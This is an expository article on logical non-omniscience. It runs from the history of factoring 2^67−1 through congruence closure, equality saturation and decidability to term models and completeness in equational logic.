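# Logical non-omniscience: unproved equalities and logical uncertainty in bounded agents

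## What logical omniscience is and why no real reasoner has it

Logical omniscience is knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, or believing every logical consequence of what one believes. Standard theories of knowledge, probability and rational choice assume that agents have it. No person or machine does, because drawing consequences takes time and memory. Real reasoners are logically non-omniscient, which means they accept some axioms but have drawn only some of the conclusions that follow. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have built several formal accounts of such reasoners.

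### The factors of 2^67 − 1

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p for which he took 2^p − 1 to be prime. The list included 67, and on that exponent he was wrong. The usual short history, which D. N. Lehmer (1919), in his review *Dickson's History of the Theory of Numbers*, tells in two sentences, is that Édouard Lucas proved 2^67 − 1 composite in 1876 and that Frank Nelson Cole found its factors in 1903:

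2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The date 1903 is secure, but 1876 is less so. Dickson repeats the 1876 date in the preface to his *History of the Theory of Numbers* (1919), but in the body he reports only that Lucas's long calculations "indicated" that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are composite. Lucas was wrong about 2^89 − 1, which R. E. Powers showed to be prime in 1911, and Archibald cites the error in *Mersenne's Numbers* as an example of Lucas's unreliability. Dickson also records that E. Fauquembergue found 2^67 − 1 composite in 1894, again without finding its factors. Mathematicians therefore knew that 2^67 − 1 was composite for at least nine years, and perhaps twenty-seven, before anyone could name its factors.

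A test of the kind Lucas devised can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The modern form starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the last number, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder on division by 2^p − 1. For an odd prime p, the number 2^p − 1 is prime exactly when the (p − 1)th entry of this sequence is 0. For p = 11 the sequence is 4, 14, 194, 788, 701, 119, 1877, 240, 282, 1736. The tenth entry is not 0, so 2^11 − 1 = 2047 is composite, although its factors, 23 and 89, never appear in the calculation.

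Finding the factors of 2^67 − 1 took a different and much longer calculation, which Cole (1903) set out in four pages in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. He first searched the numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). One combination of conditions on the remainders of x left only values of the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and further sifting left k = 287. That gives x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors. A reader can check the result with a single multiplication. When Cole read his paper to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903, people gained a proof of something that had always been true of the number.

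### Terms, theorems and models

Each side of Cole's equality is a *closed term*, an expression without free variables that names an object, in this case a number. An *axiom* is a sentence we accept without proof, such as x + 0 = x for every number x. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof, whether or not anyone has found it, so Cole's equality was already a theorem of arithmetic in 1644. For Mersenne it was an *open equality*, one that the reasoner has neither proved nor refuted. Cole made it a *proven equality*, one for which a reasoner has a proof.

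A *model* of a theory is a structure that assigns an object to every term and makes every axiom true. The natural numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication, are a model of the usual axioms of arithmetic. The rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, so every theorem is true in every model. The two sides of Cole's equality therefore name the same object in every model, and they already did in 1890, when nobody had any reason to write down the right-hand side.

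The *deductive closure* of a set of sentences is the set of all sentences that follow from it. Even a single sentence A has an infinite closure, since "A or B" follows from A for every sentence B. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion), so the closure of an inconsistent set contains every sentence of the language.

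These definitions already show that a reasoner can leave an equality open without contradicting itself. A mathematician of 1890 who accepted the axioms of arithmetic and had no view about the factors of 2^67 − 1 believed only part of what follows from those axioms, and any part of a consistent set is consistent. But someone who believed Lucas's claim that 2^89 − 1 is composite had inconsistent beliefs, because the axioms imply that it is prime, although nobody could exhibit the contradiction before Powers did his calculation. A reasoner who adds only proven equalities to its beliefs still believes too little, but that is a separate and milder failing than believing something false.

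### What the idealisation asks for, and why theorists make it

Let S be the set of sentences that a reasoner believes. The reasoner is logically omniscient if S contains its own deductive closure. Such a reasoner believes every theorem of pure logic, because those theorems follow from any set of sentences. If it believes a sentence, it also believes every provably equivalent sentence, however different the two look.

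The requirement of logical omniscience often follows from a much more modest one, that the reasoner believes the axioms and, whenever it believes both A and "if A then B", also believes B. Each such step seems easy for a competent thinker, but a proof is a finite chain of these steps, and the requirement applies however much effort the whole chain would take. A reasoner that meets it therefore believes the last line of every proof, including proofs too long for anyone to write out.

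Theorists have had decent reasons for accepting this idealisation. A theory that ignores the work of deduction can describe a belief by its content alone, without saying how the believer reached it or would phrase it. Possible-worlds models of knowledge do this, and they imply omniscience. Some philosophers also treat the idealisation as a norm that reasoners ought to approach. They don't count reasoners' failure to meet it as an objection, just as friction is no objection to the mechanics of frictionless bodies.

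*Logical Uncertainty*, an encyclopaedia entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, locates the assumption of logical omniscience in the basic step of Bayesian reasoning, which is to ask how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Answering that requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A physicist who cannot solve the equations of her own theory does not know which measurement it predicts, so she cannot say how far an actual measurement supports it.

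The idealisation does little harm when the relevant consequences are easy to draw, but it fails badly when the difficulty of drawing them is what matters. Much of modern cryptography depends on publishing a large number and keeping its factors secret. This works only because people who know the number and know arithmetic still cannot find the factors in any reasonable time, whereas a logically omniscient eavesdropper would know them immediately.

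### Where the shortfall comes from

A reasoner may fail to believe a consequence because it lacks an axiom or a rule of proof. A reasoner without some axiom of arithmetic can still be logically omniscient, if it believes everything that follows from the axioms it does have. But a reasoner that lacks a rule, or refuses to use one, misses consequences of what it accepts.

Reasoners also fall short of logical omniscience because they are unaware of some propositions. Most people who can multiply have never considered the number 2^67 − 1, and it would be strange to say they have beliefs about its factors. A logically omniscient reasoner would have those beliefs. It would also have beliefs involving every concept its language can express, including those it has never thought about, because "A or B" follows from A for any B. A question can often remove unawareness. For example, someone who has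 never wondered whether 23 divides 2047 can work it out in a minute once asked.

The most important source of non-omniscience is limited time and memory, which neither questions nor lessons can remove. Lucas and Cole already had the axioms, the rules and the number itself. It is easy to give a computer a complete set of rules for logic, but it will still hold only the consequences it has had time to derive and room to store.

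Archibald's mid-1930s survey of the 55 numbers 2^p − 1 for primes p up to 257 shows knowledge limited in this way. Mathematicians had by then proved 12 of them prime and completely factored 13 others. They knew at least one prime factor of another 16, but not the full list, and they knew that 8 were composite without knowing any factor. They did not know whether the remaining 6 were prime or composite. The axioms of arithmetic imply a definite answer in all 55 cases, so an omniscient reasoner with those axioms would have no use for the survey. For everyone else, it records how much had been worked out about each number, which varied widely.

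Faster machines have since pushed this boundary outward, but they cannot remove it. A machine can print the theorems of arithmetic so that each one eventually appears, but it will never have printed them all. Results that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936 imply that, for any consistent theory containing basic arithmetic, no mechanical procedure correctly sorts every sentence into theorems and non-theorems. It follows that no computable formula can bound the length of a theorem's shortest proof by the length of the theorem. Otherwise, one could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching all proofs up to the bound.

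### Unproved is not the same as independent

A sentence may lack a known proof because nobody has found one or because none exists. The equalities that have come up so far each have a definite truth value, the same in every model, even if nobody has settled them yet. Readers who confuse the two situations tend to conclude wrongly that such an open equality is indeterminate, or true in some models and false in others.

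A sentence is *independent* of a theory if the axioms neither prove nor refute it, however long one searches. For example, the axioms for a group (the algebraic structure with one operation, an identity and inverses) neither prove nor refute that xy = yx for all x and y, because this is true in some groups and false in others. It is true for the integers under addition, but false for the rotations of a solid body in space, where the order of two rotations can change the result.

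The axioms of arithmetic must also leave such gaps. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, with a strengthening by Rosser in 1936, that any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, has sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency, under standard conditions on how it expresses provability.

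These results do not apply to equalities such as Cole's. Evaluating a closed term built from numerals by addition, multiplication and powers takes finitely many steps, and the axioms justify each one. Every true equality between two such terms is therefore a theorem, and the axioms refute every false one. The axioms also settle whether any particular number is prime. None of the 6 unknown cases in Archibald's survey could therefore have turned out to be independent, and they were unknown only because nobody had yet done the calculations.

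It can be harder to tell whether a general statement about all numbers is provable, refutable or independent. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and Dickson recorded in 1919 that nobody knew whether an odd one exists. If one exists, a finite calculation on that number proves it, so the sentence "there is no odd perfect number" is refutable if it is false. If the sentence is true, it may be provable or independent, and a mathematician who has searched without success cannot tell from that alone which of these holds.

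Logical omniscience does not include knowledge of all mathematical truths. A logically omniscient reasoner who accepted only the usual axioms of arithmetic would know the factors of every number, but would not know whether the sentences those axioms leave undecided are true. It could not even prove from its axioms that a particular sentence is undecided. Such a proof would also prove the axioms consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. A bounded reasoner shares this ignorance and is also ignorant about sentences that do follow from what it accepts. More time can reduce this second kind of ignorance, but only a new axiom can settle an undecided sentence.

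### A coin and a digit of π

Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a cup, and someone asks whether the googolth (10^100th) decimal digit of π is odd. GreaterWrong uses the digit as its leading example and gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability, the same as for the coin. A person's *credence*, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, might well be the same in both cases. Chance doesn't distinguish them either, since the coin has already landed and the digit never changes.

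The difference lies in what would settle the question. Everything the observer knows is compatible with heads and also with tails, and reflection will not narrow this down; she has to lift the cup. This is *empirical uncertainty*. The digit, by contrast, follows from the definition of π. A person with enough paper and enough time could work it out without looking at anything in the world. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty of this sort, about what follows from what one already accepts. "Enough time" is of course a generous phrase here, since every known method for reaching the googolth digit needs something like a googol steps or more. (The statistician Leonard Savage raised a bet on a remote digit of π as a difficulty for his own theory of probability.)

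Many practical questions mix the two. If a stranger has written either 2^61 − 1 or 2^67 − 1 on a hidden card, whether the number is prime depends on both the card and arithmetic. Thinking alone can settle a logical question, but people usually draw on other evidence too. Cole wrote that when one method of showing a number prime keeps failing, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. He was assigning something like a high credence to a mathematical sentence he had not proved, and he raised it because of Lucas's earlier announcement about 2^67 − 1.

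This is common, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption of logical omniscience, as an argument on GreaterWrong shows. Let Q be the false answer about the digit, whether that is "odd" or "even". Q contradicts the definition of π, so it implies every statement, including that the person betting on the digit will win a billion dollars. If she gives Q a credence of 0.5, the bet seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars to her, which is absurd. The argument doesn't apply to the coin, because the outcome that did not occur contradicts neither logic nor arithmetic.

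To get from Q to the billion dollars, the bettor must first derive a contradiction from Q. That derivation would refute Q, and it is the calculation she has not done. Once she did it, her credence in Q would drop to 0 and the bet would lose its imaginary value. The argument therefore does not apply to a reasoner who lacks the refutation and uses only implications she has derived, but it does apply to a theory that grants her every implication from the start and still lets her be unsure of the digit.

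## How a set of proven equalities is stored and extended

A reasoner that has proved s = t and t = u can conclude that s = u without searching for a new proof. Since about 1980, computer scientists have built programs that store equalities so that such conclusions can be reached quickly. A user can stop these programs at any step and list which equalities they hold and which they still lack.

### The rules of equality

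Four rules generate every equality that follows from a set of equalities between closed terms:

- *Reflexivity*: t = t, for every term t.
- *Symmetry*: from s = t, infer t = s.
- *Transitivity*: from s = t and t = u, infer s = u.
- *Congruence*: from s = t, infer f(s) = f(t), for every function f. If f takes several arguments, they must be equal pair by pair.

The first three rules sort terms into classes of equal terms. Congruence extends an equality between small terms to the larger terms that contain them. The reverse does not hold, because unequal inputs can give equal outputs, as 3 and −3 do when squared.

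None of the four rules uses any information about f. Logicians call a function symbol *uninterpreted* when the reasoner has no axioms about it beyond the rules of equality and the particular equalities the reasoner accepts. The reasoner can infer f(a) = f(b) from a = b whether f stands for squaring or for "the mother of".

### The congruence closure algorithm

*Congruence closure* is a procedure that applies these rules to a finite list of equalities and disequalities (statements of the form s ≠ t). It deals only with the terms in the list and their *subterms*, the terms that appear inside them. This loses nothing, because whenever an equality follows, the rules can derive it without using any term outside the list and the equality in question. The University of Washington's *Congruence Closure*, a course page from 2026, sets out the procedure in three steps:

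1. Put each subterm into a class of its own.
2. For each equality, merge the classes of its two sides. Then look for terms that apply the same function to arguments in the same class, and merge their classes too. Continue until no such merge remains. This part is *propagation*.
3. Check each disequality. If both of its sides are in one class, the list is contradictory. Otherwise it is satisfiable.

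To avoid searching all the terms again after every merge, programs keep a list, for each class, of the terms that have a member of the class as an argument, since only those terms can be affected. Many also keep a table of function applications, indexed by the function and the classes of its arguments, so that applications that must be equal share an entry. *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure* (2022) reports that, with these lists and tables, congruence closure runs in time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of equalities, so doubling the number of equalities slightly more than doubles the running time.

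### From two equalities to f(a) = a

Suppose a reasoner accepts f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a, where fⁿ(a) means f applied n times to a. These equalities contain six subterms, from a to f⁵(a), which form 15 pairs of different terms. The table shows the classes after each merge and how many of the 15 pairs the program treats as equal.

| Merge | Classes afterwards | Pairs held equal |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | {a} {f(a)} {f²(a)} {f³(a)} {f⁴(a)} {f⁵(a)} | 0 |
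| f³(a) with a, as accepted | {a, f³(a)} {f(a)} {f²(a)} {f⁴(a)} {f⁵(a)} | 1 |
| f⁴(a) with f(a), by congruence | {a, f³(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} {f²(a)} {f⁵(a)} | 2 |
| f⁵(a) with f²(a), by congruence | {a, f³(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} {f²(a), f⁵(a)} | 3 |
| f⁵(a) with a, as accepted | {a, f²(a), f³(a), f⁵(a)} {f(a), f⁴(a)} | 7 |
| f³(a) with f(a), by congruence | {a, f(a), f²(a), f³(a), f⁴(a), f⁵(a)} | 15 |

The first equality, f³(a) = a, leads to two more merges. Applying f to both sides gives f⁴(a) = f(a), and applying it again gives f⁵(a) = f²(a). No further merge among these six terms is possible until the second equality, f⁵(a) = a, is added. It joins the class of f⁵(a) to the class of a, so f²(a) = a. By congruence, f³(a) = f(a), which merges the last two classes.

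Just before that last merge, the program holds both accepted equalities, and f(a) = a follows from them, but f(a) and a are still in different classes. If the program stopped here, it would hold 7 correct equalities and lack 8 others that follow, including f(a) = a. It has every premise and rule it needs to derive those 8, and only the last merge remains.

The University of Washington's version of the problem also includes the disequality f(a) ≠ a, which makes the list contradictory. A check just before the last merge would miss the contradiction, because f(a) and a are still in different classes. The algorithm's third step is therefore reliable only after propagation has finished.

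Some programs deliberately leave propagation unfinished. *egg* (2020) describes a widely used software library of the same name that separates merging from propagation. Merging two classes only adds the result to a worklist, which a later operation called rebuilding processes. The delay saves time because one pass can handle the effects of many merges. The paper's proof that rebuilding always ends uses the set of pairs that belong together by congruence but are not yet in the same class. Just before the last merge in the trace, these are the 8 missing pairs. Each step of rebuilding either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged and shortens the worklist, so both eventually become empty.

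The same result takes two lines by hand. Applying f twice to both sides of f³(a) = a gives f⁵(a) = f²(a), and since f⁵(a) = a, f²(a) = a. Applying f once more gives f³(a) = f(a), so f(a) = a. The procedure in effect finds the greatest common divisor of the exponents, as Zucker remarks of a similar example in a blog post on equational provers. For example, f⁴(a) = a and f⁶(a) = a imply f²(a) = a, but not f(a) = a.

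The finished class also implies equalities that nobody wrote down. In *Congruence Classes with Logic Variables*, Hurd (2001) runs the same example in a program that replaces subterms with a representative of their class, which reduces the six terms to the class {a, f(a)}. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a class containing a and "f of any member of this class" represents the infinite series a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. A reasoner with this class can therefore confirm that f¹⁰⁰⁰(a) = a, although it has to work through the thousand applications of f to do so.

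### Keeping the proofs

A class records that its terms are equal, but not why. To recover the reasons, many programs also keep a *proof forest*, a set of tree-shaped diagrams that link terms. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in a program that checks whether sets of formulas are satisfiable. Whenever Sundance merges two classes, it links the two terms that caused the merge and labels the link with the reason, which is either an accepted equality or the equal arguments that made congruence apply.

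For the trace above, the five merges produce five links, which form a chain:

f²(a) — f⁵(a) — a — f³(a) — f(a) — f⁴(a)

To explain why f(a) = a, the program follows the chain from f(a) through f³(a) to a. The link from f³(a) to a is an accepted equality. The link from f(a) to f³(a) comes from congruence and depends on a = f²(a), so the program next explains that equality by following the chain from a through f⁵(a) to f²(a). The link from a to f⁵(a) is the other accepted equality, and the link from f⁵(a) to f²(a) depends on f⁴(a) = f(a), which depends on f³(a) = a. The finished explanation gives the two accepted equalities and the order in which to use them, so another program can check the proof without repeating the search.

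Sundance treats "true" and "false" as terms. When it assumes that a statement holds, it merges the statement with "true". If a series of merges puts "true" and "false" in the same class, there is a contradiction. Whenever Sundance reports a contradiction, it also produces a proof.

Shah and colleagues tested Sundance on 4,086 problems that they had set aside during development. The problems came from Verus, a tool for proving that programs are correct. Sundance solved 86.7% of them within 10 seconds and, from the same premises, 90.2% within 60 seconds. More time would not help with the 8.7% of problems that need features Sundance lacks.

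### Proved, refuted and open

At any moment an equality has one of three statuses for the reasoner. In congruence closure, the classes show which:

- It is *proved* if its two sides are in the same class.
- It is *refuted* if the reasoner has found that merging its two sides leads to a class that contains both sides of an accepted disequality.
- It is *open* otherwise.

Suppose a reasoner accepts f(b) = f(c) and b ≠ c. Then f(b) = f(c) is proved and b = c is refuted, but b = f(b) is open and will stay open because it is independent of the two premises. In the unfinished trace, f(a) = a was also open, but one more step would have proved it.

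Whether an open equality should count as false depends on whether the stock is complete. A railway timetable lists every train, so if it shows none at three in the morning, passengers can conclude that none runs then. This *closed-world* reading treats whatever is missing as false, while an *open-world* reading treats it as unknown. Raymond Reiter first formalized the closed-world assumption, for databases, in 1978.

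A closed-world reading of a set of equalities can produce a contradiction if propagation has not finished. Just before the last merge in the trace, it would add f(a) ≠ a, which contradicts the two accepted equalities. A mathematician in 1890 who read the record of arithmetic this way would have denied the equality that Cole proved in 1903. Once propagation has finished, the closed-world reading is consistent, but it still adds something that the equalities do not imply. For example, it adds f(a) ≠ a to f⁴(a) = a and f⁶(a) = a, although these premises are also compatible with f(a) = a.

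Software does not always distinguish these readings. Zucker gave the prover Twee two equalities about a function foo and asked it to prove "true = false", where both words were uninterpreted names. The equalities implied neither that the two names stood for the same thing nor that they stood for different things, but when Twee finished its search, it printed "the conjecture is false". The label in the same output, "CounterSatisfiable", was more accurate, since it means only that the premises can hold while the conjecture fails.

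Mathematicians have also sorted millions of statements by status. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) took 4,694 simple laws about a single binary operation, such as x·y = y·x, and determined which laws imply which others. Implications between general laws are harder to settle than equalities between closed terms. Of the 22,033,636 possible implications, including the trivial ones from a law to itself, the project proved 8,178,279 and refuted the other 13,855,357.

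Only 10,657 of the positive results, about one in 770, needed a direct proof. The others follow because implication is transitive, and because an implication between two laws still holds when the order of the operation is reversed in both.

The project's participants also asked which implications hold when the operation acts on a finite set. They settled all except one and its mirror image. They suspect this implication is false but have no counterexample, so they list it as open.

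### Equality saturation

Congruence closure handles equalities between closed terms, but most axioms contain variables. The axiom x + 0 = x, for example, stands for infinitely many equalities, one for each term that can replace x. *Equality saturation* applies such axioms to terms stored in an *e-graph*, a network of classes in which each entry consists of a function symbol and the classes of its arguments. The program searches the e-graph for terms that match one side of an axiom, adds the corresponding other side, merges their classes, and propagates. It then repeats these steps on the enlarged e-graph.

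Because entries refer to whole classes, an e-graph can be much smaller than a list of the terms in it. Suciu and colleagues start from a term that applies a two-argument function f seven times:

f(f(f(a, a), f(a, a)), f(f(a, a), f(a, a)))

Adding the axiom f(x, x) = g(x, x) allows g to replace f in any of the seven places. This gives 2⁷ = 128 equal terms, all of which an e-graph stores with four classes and seven entries.

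Even so, some axioms make e-graphs grow very fast. There are 17,643,225,600 ways to add ten different numbers, counting every order and placement of brackets. An e-graph that records all of these as equal needs a class for each of the 1,023 different subsums, and each further number roughly doubles that count. *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation* (2026) therefore builds these two laws into congruence closure, so that the program does not apply them repeatedly as axioms.

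If the cycle stops producing anything new, the e-graph is *saturated*. If the program may use each axiom in both directions, a saturated e-graph contains every term that the axioms make equal to the starting term, so any equality with that term missing from the e-graph does not follow from the axioms. Often the cycle never stops, and *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) notes that users commonly end it with a time limit. The equalities stored by then depend on the order in which the program worked as well as on its axioms.

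*Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) compares two sets of rules in Herbie, a program that rewrites numerical formulas to reduce rounding errors and stops applying rules once its e-graph reaches 8,000 entries. One set included ready-made identities for trigonometric and exponential functions, while the other left these out but kept the definitions from which they follow. The two sets can prove the same equalities, so a logically omniscient reasoner would gain nothing from the extra identities. But Herbie produced significantly more accurate formulas with them, because without them it reached its limit before it could derive what it needed.

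### What one false equality does

Congruence closure spreads false equalities as efficiently as true ones. Suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Let a be green, and let f(x) be the colour after x. Then f³(a) = a is true, and congruence closure correctly sorts the six terms into three classes, one for each colour. But f⁵(a) = a is false, because the fifth colour after green is red. If the reasoner accepts it, the last two merges of the trace put all six terms into one class. The reasoner then holds 15 equalities, 12 of which are false, including the claim that green is amber.

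No contradiction appears, because any set of equalities would be true if everything were the same thing. The reasoner can detect the error only if it also holds a disequality, such as "green ≠ amber". Once it knows which equality was false, a proof forest shows which links to remove. Two of the five links depend on f⁵(a) = a, and deleting them restores the three correct classes.

In arithmetic, an error spreads further. Briggs and Panchekha (2022) found in *Synthesizing Mathematical Identities with E-Graphs* that Herbie's rules included both a·(1/a) = 1 and 0·a = 0. The first is wrong when a is 0. For the term 0·(1/0), the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the program derives 0 = 1. Congruence then makes 1·t equal to 0·t for every term t. Since 1·t is t and 0·t is 0, every number becomes equal to 0.

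Herbie remains useful despite this because it usually runs for too few cycles to reach the contradiction, and it goes back to an earlier state if it finds two obviously different terms equal. Briggs and Panchekha needed longer runs, so they kept only rules whose right-hand side is defined wherever the left-hand side is. But in the *à la carte* experiment, Herbie's own rules, including the unsound ones, still gave the most accurate formulas. A reasoner with little time can thus benefit from inconsistent rules that would make the results of a longer run useless.

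### Where no procedure is complete

For closed terms with uninterpreted functions, congruence closure always finishes and finds every equality that follows from the given ones. The *word problem* is to decide whether axioms that contain variables make two closed terms equal. If they do, a finite chain of substitutions leads from one term to the other, and a systematic search will eventually find it. Otherwise, the search may never end.

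Emil Post and Andrei Markov independently showed in 1947 that this can happen with associativity as the only axiom with variables. Associativity makes brackets irrelevant, so that terms become strings of letters. In 1958 Grigori Tseitin gave a short example with five letters and seven equations:

ac = ca, ad = da, bc = cb, bd = db, eca = ce, edb = de, cca = ccae

No program can decide, for every pair of strings, whether these equations make them equal. Pyotr Novikov in 1955 and William Boone in 1958 proved the corresponding result for groups, in which every letter also has an inverse. Some groups given by a finite list of letters and equations have a word problem that no program solves. In both cases, the undecidability comes from the general axioms; if the reasoner treated the operation as uninterpreted, congruence closure would decide the equations.

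A reasoner also cannot always find out in advance whether waiting will help. Suciu and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every set of rules and every starting term, whether equality saturation will end.

Other theories are decidable in principle but far too expensive in the worst case. *Presburger arithmetic* is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide every sentence in it. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every such procedure is sometimes extremely slow. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes the procedure more than

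2^(2^(cn))

steps. They proved a bound of the same form for the length of proofs. Whatever axioms one chooses, provided that a program can recognise them quickly, some true sentences of length n have no proof shorter than this. If c were 1/100, the bound for a sentence of 1,000 symbols would be 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

These worst cases depend on sentences that combine "for every" and "there is" in complicated ways. Programs such as Sundance routinely settle the simpler sentences of this kind that come up in practice. Checking an equality between two sums of particular numbers takes only as long as doing the additions.

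The length of a proof also depends on which axioms the reasoner has. Gödel's method of self-reference can produce a sentence that means "arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If such a proof existed, the sentence would be false, and arithmetic could prove its negation by checking that proof, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. Arithmetic can also prove the sentence by showing that every shorter candidate proof fails, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. A theory with the extra axiom "arithmetic is consistent" can instead use the short argument from consistency.

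In 1936, Gödel stated a general result about how much proofs in arithmetic can be shortened by moving to a stronger theory that also covers sets of numbers. He measured a proof's length by its number of lines. For every computable function F, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of arithmetic have a proof of some length k in the stronger theory but no proof in arithmetic of length F(k) or less. Gödel gave no proof, and Samuel Buss published one for this measure of length in 1994. A new axiom can therefore help a bounded reasoner settle sentences that the old axioms leave undecided, and also prove theorems whose proofs from the old axioms alone are too long for it to complete.

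## Identity in a model, provable equality, and substitution in beliefs

A congruence closure program sorts terms into classes by rules alone, without information about what the terms name, but whether an equality is true depends on what its terms name. Logicians have worked out exactly how proof and truth are related for equalities, and their results explain why a reasoner can leave most true equalities unproved without contradicting itself. The results also raise the question of what a person who has not proved an equality fails to believe if both sides name the same number, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

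### When two terms name the same object

A model consists of a non-empty set of objects, called its *domain*, an object in the domain for each constant, and an operation on the domain for each function symbol. These choices determine what every closed term names, from its smallest subterms outwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines s = t as true in a model if and only if s and t name the same object there.

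*Term Models & Equational Completeness* (Meyer, 2005) uses a small language with a two-place function symbol F, a one-place function symbol G and a constant c. In its example of a model, the objects are strings of 0s and 1s, F joins two strings, G reverses a string, and c names 001. Then G(c) names 100, and F(c, G(c)) names 001100, which reads the same in both directions. The equality G(F(c, G(c))) = F(c, G(c)) is therefore true in this model. If G instead adds a 1 to the end of a string, the left side names 00100111 and the right side names 0010011, so the equality is false.

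A claim that two terms name the same object is therefore incomplete without a specified model. In arithmetic people normally mean the natural numbers, but the axioms have other models. Even the set of all true sentences of arithmetic has models with uncountably many objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The extra objects don't affect equalities between closed terms, because no closed term names any of them.

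### Soundness and completeness

An equality is provable from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. This combines two theorems. *Soundness* means that every provable equality is true in every model of the axioms. It is proved by checking each rule in turn. Congruence, for example, preserves truth because an operation applied to the same objects must return the same result. *Completeness* is the converse, that every equality true in all models of the axioms is provable. Meyer proves both for axioms that are equations, using only the four rules of equality and a rule for substituting terms for the variables in an axiom. In 1930, Kurt Gödel published a proof of completeness for all of first-order logic, which also has "not", "or", "for every" and "there is".

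In Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, "complete" has a different meaning than in the completeness theorem. The rules of logic are complete because they prove every sentence that is true in all models of the axioms. The axioms of arithmetic are incomplete because some sentences are true in some of their models and false in others. These sentences are independent of the axioms, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of them.

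A true sentence may thus be unprovable, but an equality between closed terms of arithmetic is provable exactly when it is true. A reasoner can therefore fail to prove a true equality of this kind only if it runs out of time or memory.

### Why arithmetic settles its closed equalities

Logicians often write S(x) for the number after x, so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Call a term of this form, a row of S's followed by 0, a *numeral*. Four axioms govern addition and multiplication:

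- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)
- x · 0 = 0
- x · S(y) = x · y + x

They prove that 2 + 2 = 4 as follows:

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0

Each use of the second axiom moves one S outside the brackets, so the calculation must end. Products reduce to repeated sums in the same way. One can prove that any closed term equals some numeral by working from the inside outwards. If s and t have the same value, both provably equal the same numeral, so s = t is provable by transitivity.

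If s and t have different values, the axioms refute s = t. This takes two more axioms: 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. For example, removing an S from each side of SS0 = SSSS0 twice gives 0 = SS0, which the first of these axioms rules out.

This argument guarantees a proof but not a short one. In this notation, the numeral for 2^67 − 1 contains 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 copies of S, so nobody could write out the proof of Cole's equality that the argument describes. Decimal notation and long multiplication allow a far shorter proof, but someone still has to find the two factors.

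Meyer mentions a similar result for equations with variables. The ring axioms (the ordinary laws for addition, multiplication and minus signs) prove every equation that holds for all integers, such as (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². One can check such an equation by multiplying out both sides and comparing the results.

The situation changes when the question is whether an equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a line of work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Their result implies that, for every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list, some polynomial equation has no solution in the natural numbers, but the theory cannot prove that it has none. The course notes *The Logical Implication* mention a better-known example of independence, the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick a member from each set in any collection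 of non-empty sets. If the other usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which the axiom of choice is true and models in which it is false.

### Why an incomplete stock is consistent

Suppose a reasoner believes some true equalities about the natural numbers but lacks many others. The equalities it believes are consistent, however many it lacks. They are all true of the natural numbers, so by soundness, everything they imply is also true of the natural numbers. They therefore cannot imply both a sentence and its negation.

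The *term model* gives more information, since it shows what the world could be like if only the derivable equalities were true. Meyer takes classes of terms as its objects, putting two terms in the same class if the axioms prove them equal. Each constant names the class that contains it. Applying f to a class gives the class that contains f(t), where t is any term in the original class.

That last instruction works only if every choice of t leads to the same class. The congruence rule ensures this, because if the axioms prove t = u, they also prove f(t) = f(u). In the finished model, s = t is true exactly when s and t are in the same class, that is, when the axioms prove s = t. Completeness follows, since any equality the axioms do not prove is false in this model and so is not true in every model.

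For the four axioms of arithmetic above, the term model of the closed terms is a copy of the natural numbers. The class for 4 contains 2 + 2, 2 · 2, 1 + 3 and infinitely many other terms. The class for 2^67 − 1 has always contained the product that Cole wrote down in 1903, because membership depends on what can be proved from the axioms, not on what anyone has proved.

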